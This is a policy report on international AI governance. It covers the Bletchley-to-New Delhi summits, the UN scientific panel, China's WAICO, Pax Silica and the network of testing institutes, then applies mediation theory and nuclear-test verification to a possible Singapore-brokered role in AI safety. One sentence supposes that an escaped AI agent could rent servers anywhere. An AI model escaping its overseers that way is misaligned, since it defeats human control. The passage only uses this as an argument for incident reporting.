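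France widened the agenda of the Paris summit, which it co-chaired with India. US Vice President JD Vance told the other leaders that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and the United States refused to sign the summit's statement. Britain also refused, for nearly the opposite reason. Its government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Adding more on security might have satisfied Britain, but would probably not have persuaded the United States to sign. The summit's most tangible result was Current AI, a public-interest AI foundation that started with $400 million.

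India focused the New Delhi summit on access to AI and its use in development. The summit's declaration attracted the most signatories of the four, including the United States and Britain, which could sign easily because its measures were voluntary and mainly concerned with spreading the benefits of AI. Leading companies agreed to share anonymised data on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. Such testing could improve safety by revealing safeguards that work in English but fail in Hindi, though it does not address the loss of control that worried the scientists at Bletchley Park.

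The subject changed partly because later hosts invited more countries without frontier models, whose governments had other priorities, and partly because a new US administration regarded talk of safety as a threat to American companies. Safety work continued, but it moved from the leaders' meetings to the scientific report and the network of institutes.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park asked for a regular scientific assessment of AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and its secretariat is at Britain's AI Security Institute. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition appeared shortly before the Paris summit. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) each nominated one person to an advisory panel for the 2026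 edition.

The nominees advise the AI report's writers, who have full discretion over its content and can describe a danger that a government would prefer to play down. However, no government has to accept their findings. By contrast, governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries line by line. That process is slow and sometimes weakens the wording, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily reject it later. The AI report makes no policy recommendations, which makes it easier for rival governments to take part.

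The United States backed the first International AI Safety Report but not the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed to TIME. The report was still published because it did not need American approval. But one of its purposes was to give governments a common account of the risks, and it serves that purpose less well without the support of the country with the most advanced models.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

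In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies for AI, a scientific panel and an annual meeting of governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. When the Assembly approved the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The founding resolution excludes military uses of AI from both bodies' work, so they cannot address one of the main dangers that the United States and China discuss.

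The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The panel presented a preliminary report, in which it warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI can do. The panel's members had completed the report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in the magazine Tech Policy Press that the report did not establish the panel's independence.

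The panel's report and Bengio's overlap considerably. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) summarizes a discussion on 23 July in which officials and experts observed that both reports cover job losses, biological risks and threats to personal autonomy, and that both find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a model. A second report with similar conclusions adds little scientific knowledge, but it may persuade governments that had no nominee on Bengio's panel and would distrust a project that began in Britain.

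In the consultations before the Geneva session, governments put capacity-building first, meaning help with the skills, computing power and data that countries need to use AI, while nearly every other group consulted put safety first. The governments' choice is understandable, since 2.2 billion people are still offline and many countries have no frontier developer to regulate. But a forum in which every state has an equal voice will probably spend much of its time on access to AI, which could limit the UN's work on frontier risk.

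Several participants in the Brookings discussion saw the session as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, and they welcomed the panel's attention to safety and security as well as capacity. Others found the debate abstract and pointed out that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, although the panel's work continues for longer. Governments would have to renew the Dialogue while the UN changes its leadership, since Guterres's term ends in December 2026.

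The UN's telecommunications agency started a separate body that same summer, the AI for Good Global Commission, which first met on 8 July. Its members, about 44 in all, include the leaders of Rwanda, Estonia and Singapore and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. The commission gives small states direct contact with companies that they could not easily summon on their own. However, its priority is connecting people who lack internet access, and it has no authority over its members' companies.

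### Competing meetings in the summer of 2026

Within five weeks, governments met in four settings with different conveners and little common purpose. The table draws mainly on the Brookings guide.

| Meeting | Convener | Main subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 summit, Évian, June | France | Deployment of AI, with the heads of leading companies | An initiative on open-source AI |
| Pax Silica summit, Washington, 25–26 June | United States | Supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths | Statement favouring growth, signed by the United States and 34 other nations |
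| Global Dialogue, Geneva, 6–7 July | United Nations | Opportunities, risks and unequal access | Preliminary report by the scientific panel |
| World AI Conference, Shanghai, 17–20 July | China | Access to AI and cooperation | Agreement on a new organisation, signed by 29 countries |

The Shanghai agreement, which the countries signed on the eve of the conference, creates the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang had proposed such a body in July 2025, and Xi had promoted it at that year's APEC summit. WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its stated aims include wider access to AI and safe and ethical use, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

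The list of founders has a clear political slant, though it is longer than critics sometimes suggest. Officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so most of those present did not sign. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and regarded the organisation as largely an exercise in appearances. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists 10 African and 12 Asian founders, along with Russia, Brazil, Serbia and others. Impressions of African support may differ because ten countries are more than a third of the founders but less than a fifth of Africa's countries.

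CCTV reported that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed the WAICO agreement at the end of July. By November the organisation had 38 founding members. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to ratify it. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, according to Xinhua. He also said work was still needed to get the organisation running.

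WAICO therefore looks more like a development agency than a regulator of frontier AI. This makes it attractive to governments that want models and training, and it requires little of Chinese developers. Just Security, an American law and policy forum, traces the strategy to China's 2025 action plan for global AI governance, which presented China as a supporter of multilateral cooperation in contrast to American export controls. Some participants in the Brookings discussion thought China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy, which would mean that a country can get much of the benefit without joining WAICO.

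The American alternative, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 as a non-binding declaration on technology supply chains. Ten partners joined in June, bringing the total to 24 signatories. Participants in the Brookings discussion questioned what the initiative offers, because it has no public plan and little money for its ambitions. They thought many signatories mainly wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. Stan (2026) reports in *China pitches free AI for the developing world* that the same concern came up at the G7, which discussed access for "trusted partners".

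A government can join both groups. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in July, weeks after joining Pax Silica. Its membership of both shows that states can still work with both sides despite the rivalry, though it does not make Kazakhstan a mediator. Working with both could become harder if either power made access to its models or chips depend on loyalty.

### American opposition to global rules

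The Trump administration signed the New Delhi Declaration, but at the same summit White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told delegates that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. He argued that bureaucracy and central control would hold the technology back.

Trump repeated the message to APEC leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, saying that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026) reported that he promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on notes from White House reporters, instead reported that he opposed "robust regulation". The first phrase refers to rules from international bodies, while the second would also cover strict national rules. Both reports suggest a broad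 objection, since IANS also quotes him as opposing "anything to control and stifle SI". He did not name a rule or proposal he wanted to stop.

The day before, Xi had called on Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). Benton (2026), in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, contrasted the two leaders' positions. The positions do differ, but neither leader offered to accept an outside limit on his own country's developers. China can support global governance without giving up much as long as the United States blocks anything strict, and no one yet knows what China would accept if the United States changed its position.

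The American objection has some merit. The General Assembly gives each state one vote, so countries without frontier models could approve rules that burden almost entirely two other countries. A worldwide rule would also be hard to amend, and AI changes quickly enough to make a bad one harmful. These arguments count against a global regulator, but they are much weaker against a shared definition of an AI incident or a common way to report one, because neither would stop a company from building anything.

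The United States also takes part in international arrangements when it can shape the terms. It leads Pax Silica, deals directly with China and belongs to the network of testing institutes. Its position is closer to preferring small groups and voluntary promises than to refusing all cooperation.

### The network of AI safety institutes

At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU agreed that their technical bodies should work together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

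The members work together mainly by testing the same model and comparing results. They first tested Llama 3.1, an open model from the US company Meta, on its general knowledge, its ability to answer from a given text without inventing facts, and its performance in several languages. In a later exercise on agents, testers gave models tools and tasks in several languages and looked for leaks of sensitive information, help with fraud and weaknesses in cybersecurity.

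If two institutes test the same model and disagree about its dangers, their governments cannot use the results to set a common threshold, and a declaration cannot settle the disagreement. Joint testing exercises let the institutes repeat each other's tests and find out whether the disagreement comes from the model or the method. The institutes do not decide whether a company may release a model, though, and several depend on companies for access to unreleased systems.

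The network dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already removed the word from their names. The new name accurately describes the joint tests, and it probably made membership easier for an American administration that disliked the old language.

China was not among the network's founders, and there is no public sign that it has joined since. Members can download and test most leading Chinese models without its help. But they lack Chinese testers' knowledge of how those models behave, and China has no part in developing methods that could become international standards. Sharing tests involving cyberattacks or biological weapons with a rival would be risky, as it would be in the bilateral talks. Testing for ordinary failures in different languages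 would be a safer start, and the network has already done this without using secret information.

### Conferences on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. As with the summits, the final texts are not legally binding. Support from the major powers has fallen at each meeting.

| Conference | Text | Countries endorsing it | United States | China |
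|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

The Call to Action was a general appeal for responsible use, while the later texts were more specific about what armed forces should do. The A Coruña text includes human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, and careful testing and training. More detailed promises give governments more reasons to refuse, but that cannot fully explain the fall in 2026, since the Trump administration was wary of multilateral promises in general. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits without restricting themselves more than their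 adversaries did.

Nine months after the United States and China declined to sign the REAIM text in A Coruña, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported. China has not confirmed this. Any such promise between the two countries that matter most is at best vague, and less detailed than the one the 35 signatories made in A Coruña about how armed forces should put human responsibility into practice. A middle power could offer the REAIM texts as a source of definitions, since Washington and Beijing could borrow a sentence without endorsing the document or attending the next conference.

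### Can universal forums handle frontier risk?

Nearly all the leading developers of frontier models are in the United States and China. A limit on training would cover most of the danger if only these two states accepted it, and very little without them. A universal forum therefore cannot replace an agreement between the two powers on how fast to develop AI.

Other tasks need many more countries to take part. Police can act against a criminal who uses an AI model only where they have jurisdiction, and an escaped AI agent may rent servers anywhere. A system for reporting incidents becomes more useful with each country that joins, because each can detect problems and be harmed by them. When countries share dangerous test results, however, each additional member makes a leak more likely.

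The OECD already has a taxonomy of AI incidents that governments could build on for incident reports. Participants in the Brookings discussion described efforts to get more countries to use it. They worried that different reporting rules would make incidents hard to compare, and noted that even California and New York had to coordinate their definitions. The US-China incident channel has no published definition of an incident, so its negotiators could adapt the OECD's, but China is not an OECD member and may dislike using a text it did not help write. The UN could give a similar definition broader legitimacy, although this would take longer.

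Participants in the Brookings discussion expected little from the General Assembly in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models. One speaker compared the UN's most plausible role to that of a conductor who coordinates existing institutions. This modest role suits an organisation with broad membership and no frontier laboratories, but it would still require the major powers to share some of what they learn.

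If two governments keep making the main decisions, smaller states lose some influence over definitions and thresholds that will later affect them, and they may receive warnings late or not at all. They also have no say when a major power restricts a model their companies depend on. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in June 2026 because the US government had barred all non-Americans from using them. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said the episode showed how vulnerable Europe, Canada and others could be.

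More influence at the UN would not have restored that access. Earlier that month, before the models were withdrawn, Canada had announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative. After the withdrawal, Prime Minister Mark Carney said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". Some companies outside the United States already combine American and Chinese models. Both approaches reduce a country's dependence, but neither gives it a place in the talks on safety. If more countries had frontier developers, more governments would have to agree.

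## What a mediating state does, and when neutrality helps

A country without frontier developers has no seat in the talks between Washington and Beijing, but it can offer to help with them. This help ranges from providing a conference room, which commits the country to almost nothing, to inspecting data centres, which would make it part of the agreement.

### From conference room to inspection

*International Mediation* (Zartman and Touval, 1985) draws on eight case studies, mostly of armed conflicts, to describe three roles for a mediator. A communicator carries messages between parties that cannot or will not talk directly. A formulator suggests solutions the parties have not thought of. A manipulator uses its own resources, such as aid or the threat of siding with one party, to push them towards an agreement. *Mediating International Conflicts* (Bercovitch and Lee, 2003) treats these roles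 as increasing levels of involvement. The table below divides them more finely and adds verification.

| Role | What the third country does | Zartman and Touval's term | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | Provides a room, visas and security | None | Good offices |
| Convenor | Chooses the subject and invites the participants | None | Good offices |
| Carrier of messages | Passes on questions, offers and replies | Communicator | Good offices |
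| Author of proposals | Drafts terms that neither side has put forward | Formulator | Mediation |
| Provider of inducements | Offers money, access or support in return for agreement | Manipulator | Mediation |
| Verifier | Checks whether the parties do what they promised | None | Verification |

A state that provides only a venue and leaves the rest to the participants is not mediating. In 1958 experts from East and West met in Geneva to discuss how to detect nuclear tests. Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, describes the conference as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West, with one Western delegation facing four Eastern ones. No Swiss delegation took part. The case would be harder to classify if the Swiss had refused a visa to one of the experts, because they would then have helped decide who attended, which is a convenor's job.

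A convenor may ask each government in private which subjects it would refuse to discuss, and leave those off the agenda. Each side can then guess the other's limits from what is missing, even though the convenor hasn't passed on any messages. If the convenor explains who objected to what, it becomes a carrier of messages.

Zartman and Touval point out that a messenger needs tact as well as accuracy. Too much tact, however, can change the message. Suppose Beijing refuses to report any incident that involves its armed forces, and the messenger tells Washington that Beijing would rather start with civilian incidents. The messenger has invented a compromise that Beijing never offered, and is now writing proposals instead of relaying positions.

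A proposal is harder to separate from an inducement when the third country would pay for part of the plan. If a small state suggested that American and Chinese experts test models together on computers it supplied, the computers would be both a term of the agreement and a gift. They count as an inducement if either side would reject the same plan without them.

Algeria's part in ending the Iran hostage crisis in 1981 falls between inducement and verification. The United States had frozen Iranian assets after revolutionaries seized its embassy staff in Tehran. Under the settlement, Algeria's central bank held money from these assets in escrow and released it only after Algeria had certified that the hostages had left Iran. The money was an inducement, but it already belonged to Iran. Algeria's own contribution was the certification, which is closer to verification.

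### The argument for small-state brokers

The case for a small state as a broker on AI safety has four premises:

1. The rivals share an interest that they cannot act on alone.
2. A third party lowers the cost of contact between them.
3. A state that will not build frontier AI is acceptable to both.
4. That state is also competent enough to be useful.

The United States and China share an interest in preventing accidents and misuse, and neither can protect itself fully alone. This gives them a reason to deal with each other, as they did in 2026, but a broker is useful only if they cannot manage the problem together. Zartman and Touval found that a mediator's influence comes above all from the parties' need for a solution they cannot reach by themselves. A mediator can make them more aware of this need but cannot create it. In Namibia, five Western governments could not convince South Africa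 and its opponents that they had to settle, and the talks stalled. Governments are more likely to change course when they must choose between damaging escalation and concessions, as Iran and Iraq had to in 1975. The AI race has not yet forced such a choice on Washington or Beijing, though a serious accident might.

A third party clearly makes contact easier when rivals have no embassies in each other's capitals, or when talking openly would be politically dangerous at home. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, give Iran and the United States as an example of the first situation. Israel was in the second before the Oslo Accords, when Norway provided cover for secret talks with the Palestinians. Neither obstacle currently prevents American and Chinese leaders from meeting. The case for a third party is stronger for scientists, some of whom worry about travelling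 to each other's countries.

Carrying messages is less useful than it seems. In an example from Fey and Ramsay, one state demands a share of something worth 1, and the other accepts the demand or fights. The first state would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost it 0.1. It thinks fighting is equally likely to cost its opponent 0.1 or 0.5. If it demands *p* + 0.1, the opponent always accepts. If it demands *p* + 0.5, only an opponent with the higher cost accepts, but the first state's average payoff rises to *p* + 0.2, which is half of (*p* + 0.5) plus half of (*p* − 0.1). The first state therefore makes the larger demand and accepts an even chance of war.

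An opponent with high costs wants to appear to have low costs, because it would then face a smaller demand. It has the same reason to lie to a mediator who will repeat what it says. Fey and Ramsay prove this for a wide range of bargaining situations, whatever the mediator's preferences. A mediator who knows only what the two sides have said cannot achieve anything they could not achieve by talking directly.

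One study used records of 688 disputes between 1937 and 1984 to compare phases of the same dispute. Go-betweens without earlier fact-finding had no statistically significant effect on whether a dispute ended, but arbitration and conciliation did. So did simpler help with direct communication, such as providing a meeting place, which was associated with nearly three times the odds that the dispute would end. The true effect is probably smaller, because third parties may offer a meeting place mainly to rivals who are already willing to talk. Still, the result is encouraging for countries that would rather host talks than carry messages.

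Fey and Ramsay also describe an experiment with a similar result, in which 212 American students negotiated over a border dispute by computer. Mediators who could only relay messages made an agreement more likely, but the outcome for the negotiators improved only when mediators could also offer rewards and punishments.

The third premise, that a state which does not build frontier AI is acceptable to both sides, wrongly assumes that acceptability depends on distance from the parties. According to Zartman and Touval, parties accept a mediator because they expect a better outcome, and closeness to one side can be an advantage. Pakistan let the Soviet Union mediate its conflict with India in 1966, although Moscow was India's friend, because Moscow seemed able to bring India to an agreement. The United States accepted Algeria in the hostage crisis because Algerian diplomats could reach people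 close to Ayatollah Khomeini. A country with no frontier developer has no model of its own to promote, which removes one reason for suspicion but does not enable it to deliver a concession from either power.

A mediating state has interests of its own. It may want chips, access to models, or prestige. Zartman and Touval observe that small and medium states have few ways other than mediation to raise their standing, and may also mediate to avoid taking sides. These motives are not an obstacle if both powers can tolerate them. Dependence is a greater problem, because a government that needs American chips or Chinese trade may hesitate to tell either power something unwelcome.

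A mediator's competence matters a great deal, at least in armed conflicts. The political scientist Burcu Savun estimated how the chance of success varied with a mediator's independent information about the parties, which she measured by its embassies, trade and alliances with them. In Fey and Ramsay's summary of her results, the chance rose from 1.4 per cent with no information to 6 per cent with a low level, 18 per cent with a medium level and 40 per cent with a high level. *Third party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* (2020) also found that diplomatic knowledge of the parties matters significantly in civil wars.

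Knowledge of this kind comes from close ties, so it is hard for a country to be both well informed and distant. In AI, a broker also needs technical knowledge, including knowledge of models that companies have not yet released. A close American ally is probably best placed to get access to an American company's unreleased models, but Beijing would have most reason to doubt that ally's findings.

### Bargaining: why a peace-seeker is not believed

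The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that a mediator who wants only a peaceful settlement, and does not care about its terms, may be useless, though many people assume that such a mediator is a good one. He examined one common task of mediators, which is to warn a government that its opponent will not back down.

Suppose Washington insists that incident reports name the AI model involved, and Beijing objects. Standing firm is worth 100 to Washington if Beijing yields, and 0 if Beijing resists and the talks collapse. A compromise is worth 50. Washington thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing will resist. Standing firm is then worth 70 on average (0.7 × 100), which is more than the compromise, so Washington stands firm and runs a 30 per cent risk of collapse.

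Now a third country learns what Beijing will do. If it cares only about keeping the talks alive, it will always warn that Beijing will resist, because the warning could persuade Washington to compromise. Washington knows this and ignores the warning, so Washington's expected payoff stays at 70.

A partisan mediator that wants Washington to get as much as it safely can has no reason to give a false warning, so Washington can believe what it says. Washington will then stand firm when Beijing would yield and compromise when Beijing would resist. Its expected payoff rises to 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85, and the talks never collapse, which is the outcome the peace-seeking mediator wanted but could not bring about.

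The gain depends on how well informed the partisan is. If its reports are correct with probability *a*, whichever way Beijing leans, following them is worth 50*a* + 35, which exceeds 70 only if *a* is greater than 0.7. A partisan that is right 80 per cent of the time adds 5 points instead of 15, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time adds nothing.

Kydd's full model allows offers of any size and includes a value for how much the mediator cares about the share that goes to the side it advises. A value of 0 means not at all, and 1 means as much as that side does. With the numbers in his example, the mediator tells the truth only if the value is between about 0.78 and 1.38. Below that range, it would exaggerate the danger to secure a deal. Above that range, it would play down the danger because it would rather risk a fight than see the side it advises make a concession.

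Two cases illustrate the argument. In 1982, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig had an envoy tell Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but Galtieri, who knew Haig sympathised with Britain, did not believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while Russian officials were warning Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously. Russia was Serbia's friend, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd acknowledges that another scholar doubts whether Russia still shared Milosevic's aims or whether the threat of invasion mattered.

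Haig's failure also helps explain why good mediators are rare. He could judge British intentions well because he had worked with British officials for years, but the same connection made him useless to Argentina. Washington would believe a government's advice about Beijing only if that government sympathized with Washington and had good sources in Beijing, and few governments meet both conditions.

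Statistical studies give Kydd some support. One found that conflicts with neutral interventions lasted longer than those with biased ones. Another, of crises between 1918 and 1988, found that states that started a crisis did worse when they were allied with the mediator, as the theory predicts if mediators extract concessions from their allies. However, many of those mediators were great powers and may have used threats or rewards.

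### Trust: why even-handedness can help

In other disputes, each side fears that the other will exploit its good faith. In *The Honest Broker*, a working paper that led to a 2006 journal article, Kydd (2005) asks who can build trust in this situation. In the model, two states each choose to cooperate or defect. In the AI race, cooperating means being cautious and defecting means racing. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each state and mutual defection is worth 0. A state that defects alone gets *b*, and the state it exploits gets −*a*.

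A state is trustworthy if *b* is no greater than 1, because it then gains nothing by cheating a cooperative partner. It may still defect out of fear. If *p* is the probability that the other side will cooperate, a state cooperates only if *b* ≤ 1 + *a* − *a*/*p*. When *a* and *b* are both 0.5, this is the stag hunt on a different scale, and cooperation again requires *p* to be at least one half.

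Suppose Washington puts *p*, the probability that China is cautious, at 0.4. Washington will race, although it would prefer mutual caution. A third country then examines China's conduct. It vouches for China 90 per cent of the time if China is cautious, and 30 per cent of the time if China is racing. If it vouches for China, *p* rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.18), or about 0.67, which is high enough for Washington to choose caution. If the third country vouched for China whatever it found, *p* would stay at 0.4.

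To be believed by both sides, a mediator must sometimes be willing to say that one side cannot be trusted, even if this ends the talks. Kydd shows that in a single round of mediation, a mediator is credible to both sides only if it prefers no deal to a deal in which either side cheats the other. A mediator that only wants peace fails here too, because it would vouch even for a side that meant to cheat. A mediator biased toward Washington could honestly warn the Americans about China, but it would also encourage Beijing to trust the United States when the United States meant to cheat.

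Even-handedness therefore helps if it means caring about both sides' losses, but not if it means having no preference about the outcome. A country that would suffer from either American or Chinese dominance has the right motive, since it wants an agreement that neither power can use to get ahead. Kydd adds that such a mediator must not fear conflict too much, or it will say whatever keeps the peace.

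A mediator that expects further work has another reason to be honest. If governments stop using a mediator that vouched for a party that cheated, the prospect of losing future work can outweigh a mild bias. Kydd suggests that the Scandinavian countries, which specialise in resolving conflicts, could give their diplomats this incentive. By contrast, President Bill Clinton had much to gain from an Israeli-Palestinian settlement at Camp David in 2000, and little prospect of mediating anything comparable again.

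Mediators can also be neutral as a group. In *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, Menninga (2023) found that balanced mediation efforts in civil wars between 1989 and 2005 were more likely to produce an agreement, and that the strength of the effect depended on the number of mediators. According to Zartman and Touval, the Organization of African Unity's commissions tended to consist of friends of each side instead of impartial members. On AI, an American ally and a country close to China could work as a pair, each advising the government that trusts it.

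### Which model fits AI safety

In some AI disputes, the two sides are mainly bargaining over concessions, such as the United States relaxing its chip controls or China stopping its companies from publishing powerful models. Each side has reason to exaggerate how firmly it will resist. Neither would have much reason to believe a neutral country's warning that the other will not back down, though that country could still host talks or draft a compromise.

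Mutual caution and honest incident reports are closer to the trust model, but only if the AI race is a trust dilemma. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, *b* is greater than 1 and a mediator's assurances have no effect. People who disagree about which game applies therefore also disagree about whether a neutral country can help.

A country most alarmed by AI may be poorly suited to building trust between the United States and China. If its government believed that an AI race could kill everyone, it might want a slowdown so much that it would vouch for both powers on weak evidence. Washington and Beijing would then have reason to discount its assurances, just as they would discount warnings from a mediator seeking peace. It would be more credible if it had once told them that a safety promise was inadequate.

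Reputation is also a weaker check in AI than in a peace process. People usually notice when a government breaks a ceasefire, but a company could skip a promised test or train a more powerful model in secret, and the country that vouched for it might keep its good reputation for years.

The greatest difficulty for a small state is obtaining information that the major powers lack. To change Washington's mind about Chinese laboratories, it would need information that American intelligence agencies did not have. Few countries can get that through espionage or diplomatic contacts, but they have a better chance if both the United States and China let them collect technical evidence.

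### Facts that rivals can check

In both of Kydd's models, the mediator's motives matter because the listener cannot check what the mediator says. This problem does not arise with evidence that the listener can examine. Fey and Ramsay likewise exclude monitoring from their negative conclusion, because a monitor can observe conduct directly instead of relying on what the parties say. The best precedent is the detection of nuclear tests, in which Sweden and Norway played a large part.

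The main technical problem in verifying a test ban was distinguishing underground explosions from earthquakes. The two can produce similar seismic waves, so a government could deny a test if outsiders could not tell them apart. In 1976 Sweden formally proposed a group of experts on monitoring, according to the record of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1976), the negotiating forum in Geneva. The forum set up the Group of Scientific Experts that July, according to Console's *The GSE Story*. The CTBTO, the body that prepares for the test ban treaty to take effect, traces the idea to Sweden's defence research institute and says Sweden chaired the group from the beginning. Sweden also offered to host an international data centre, and the Dutch delegate to the conference welcomed the offer.

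Norway contributed instruments and scientists. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, describe a seismic array that Norway built between 1968 and 1970 in an area well suited to recording Soviet tests. It had 22 clusters of six short-period seismometers, spread over about 110 kilometres. A wave reaches the sensors at slightly different times, and scientists can use the differences to work out its direction. They can then line up the recordings and add them, so that the signal grows faster than the random noise. With 132 sensors, this can improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of up to about 11, the square root of 132.

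Norway was hardly neutral, since it belonged to NATO and the US defence department's research agency paid for the array. Norwegian scientists could still take part in the group because experts from other countries could compare Norwegian recordings with their own. The group, which included scientists from both sides of the Cold War, developed common methods and ran three worldwide trials, starting in 1984, 1991 and 1995.

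The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 drew heavily on this work. The UN General Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, and its monitoring network later detected all six North Korean tests. The treaty's technical staff collect and process the data, but each member state decides whether another has broken the rules. Ringdal and colleagues point out that member states therefore need their own experts. A small country can supply evidence under such a system without having to accuse a great power of cheating.

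Being able to detect nuclear tests did not make governments want a treaty banning them. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor tests about as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, but negotiators finished the treaty only after the Cold War. It takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Several had not done so when Ringdal and colleagues completed their history in 2021, and Russia withdrew its ratification two years later. All three took part in the work they describe, so their account may give the scientists too much credit, but they are frank that the treaty is not yet in force.

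AI training is harder to monitor from abroad than nuclear testing. Seismic waves from a test cross borders, whereas a training run leaves few traces in other countries. Satellites can show a large data centre, and its electricity use may suggest how hard the chips are working, but neither reveals what the chips are computing. To learn that, outsiders would need access to the site, or devices in the chips that both governments trusted.

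Tests of published models are the closest equivalent in AI to seismic data. A small country's AI safety institute could test an open Chinese model and record the settings, the number of attempts and the results. American experts could repeat the test on their own copy, so they would not need to trust the institute. Chinese experts could not do the same with a closed American model unless its developer gave them access. Some test questions, such as those about biological weapons, are also too dangerous to share.

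One solution is a secure laboratory run by a third country, where experts from both powers could watch a test without taking away the model or the questions. They would not have to take the host's word for the results, but its neutrality would still matter, because an American company would have to trust it not to let China copy the model, and Chinese officials would have to trust it not to tamper with the test. The host would also need security good enough to keep out both powers' intelligence services.

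Scientists could try this before the governments agree on any limits. The Group of Scientific Experts held its first worldwide trial twelve years before there was a treaty to verify.

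## Singapore as a meeting place for rival AI researchers

In April 2025 and May 2026, Singapore brought American and Chinese AI researchers together to agree on what safety research the world needs. Each meeting, called the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, produced a text known as the Singapore Consensus. Singaporean officials organised both meetings and helped write the texts.

### Why both powers accept Singapore

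Singapore has close ties with both the United States and China. American warships and aircraft use its bases under a 1990 agreement, which the two governments extended in 2019 until 2035. China has been its largest trading partner since 2013, and the two navies hold occasional exercises. *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both* (Yew, 2026) reports that Singapore and China welcomed the start of talks to upgrade their free trade agreement in November 2026. Singapore is therefore closer to Washington on defence, but it has too much at stake in China to act simply as an American ally.

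Singapore has also hosted meetings between rival leaders. Xi Jinping met Taiwan's then president, Ma Ying-jeou, there in 2015, and Donald Trump met the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, there in 2018.

Singapore has no frontier AI developer, and so no leading model to promote or protect. Its national AI programme adapts open American and Chinese models to Southeast Asian languages. In 2025 Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who helped organise the first exchange, told WIRED that Singapore knew it would not build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans) and would have it "done to them". He concluded that Singapore had a strong interest in getting the countries that would build it to talk to each other.

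Singapore has considerable technical expertise. Harjani (2025) cites one measure of AI innovation on which it ranked seventh in the world in 2023, with 0.98 patents granted per 100,000 inhabitants.

### What Singapore wants in return

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said when she opened the 2026 exchange that the country could not outspend the largest AI powers (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). Singapore hopes instead to attract researchers and companies as a place where people trust AI because others have tested it properly. Hosting the world's best-known safety researchers helps build that reputation.

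Teo also worried about relying on systems that Singapore does not control and cannot fully inspect. If one failed, Singaporean officials might not know how it worked or who had set the rules for its use. She wanted small countries to influence international standards together, since few could do so alone.

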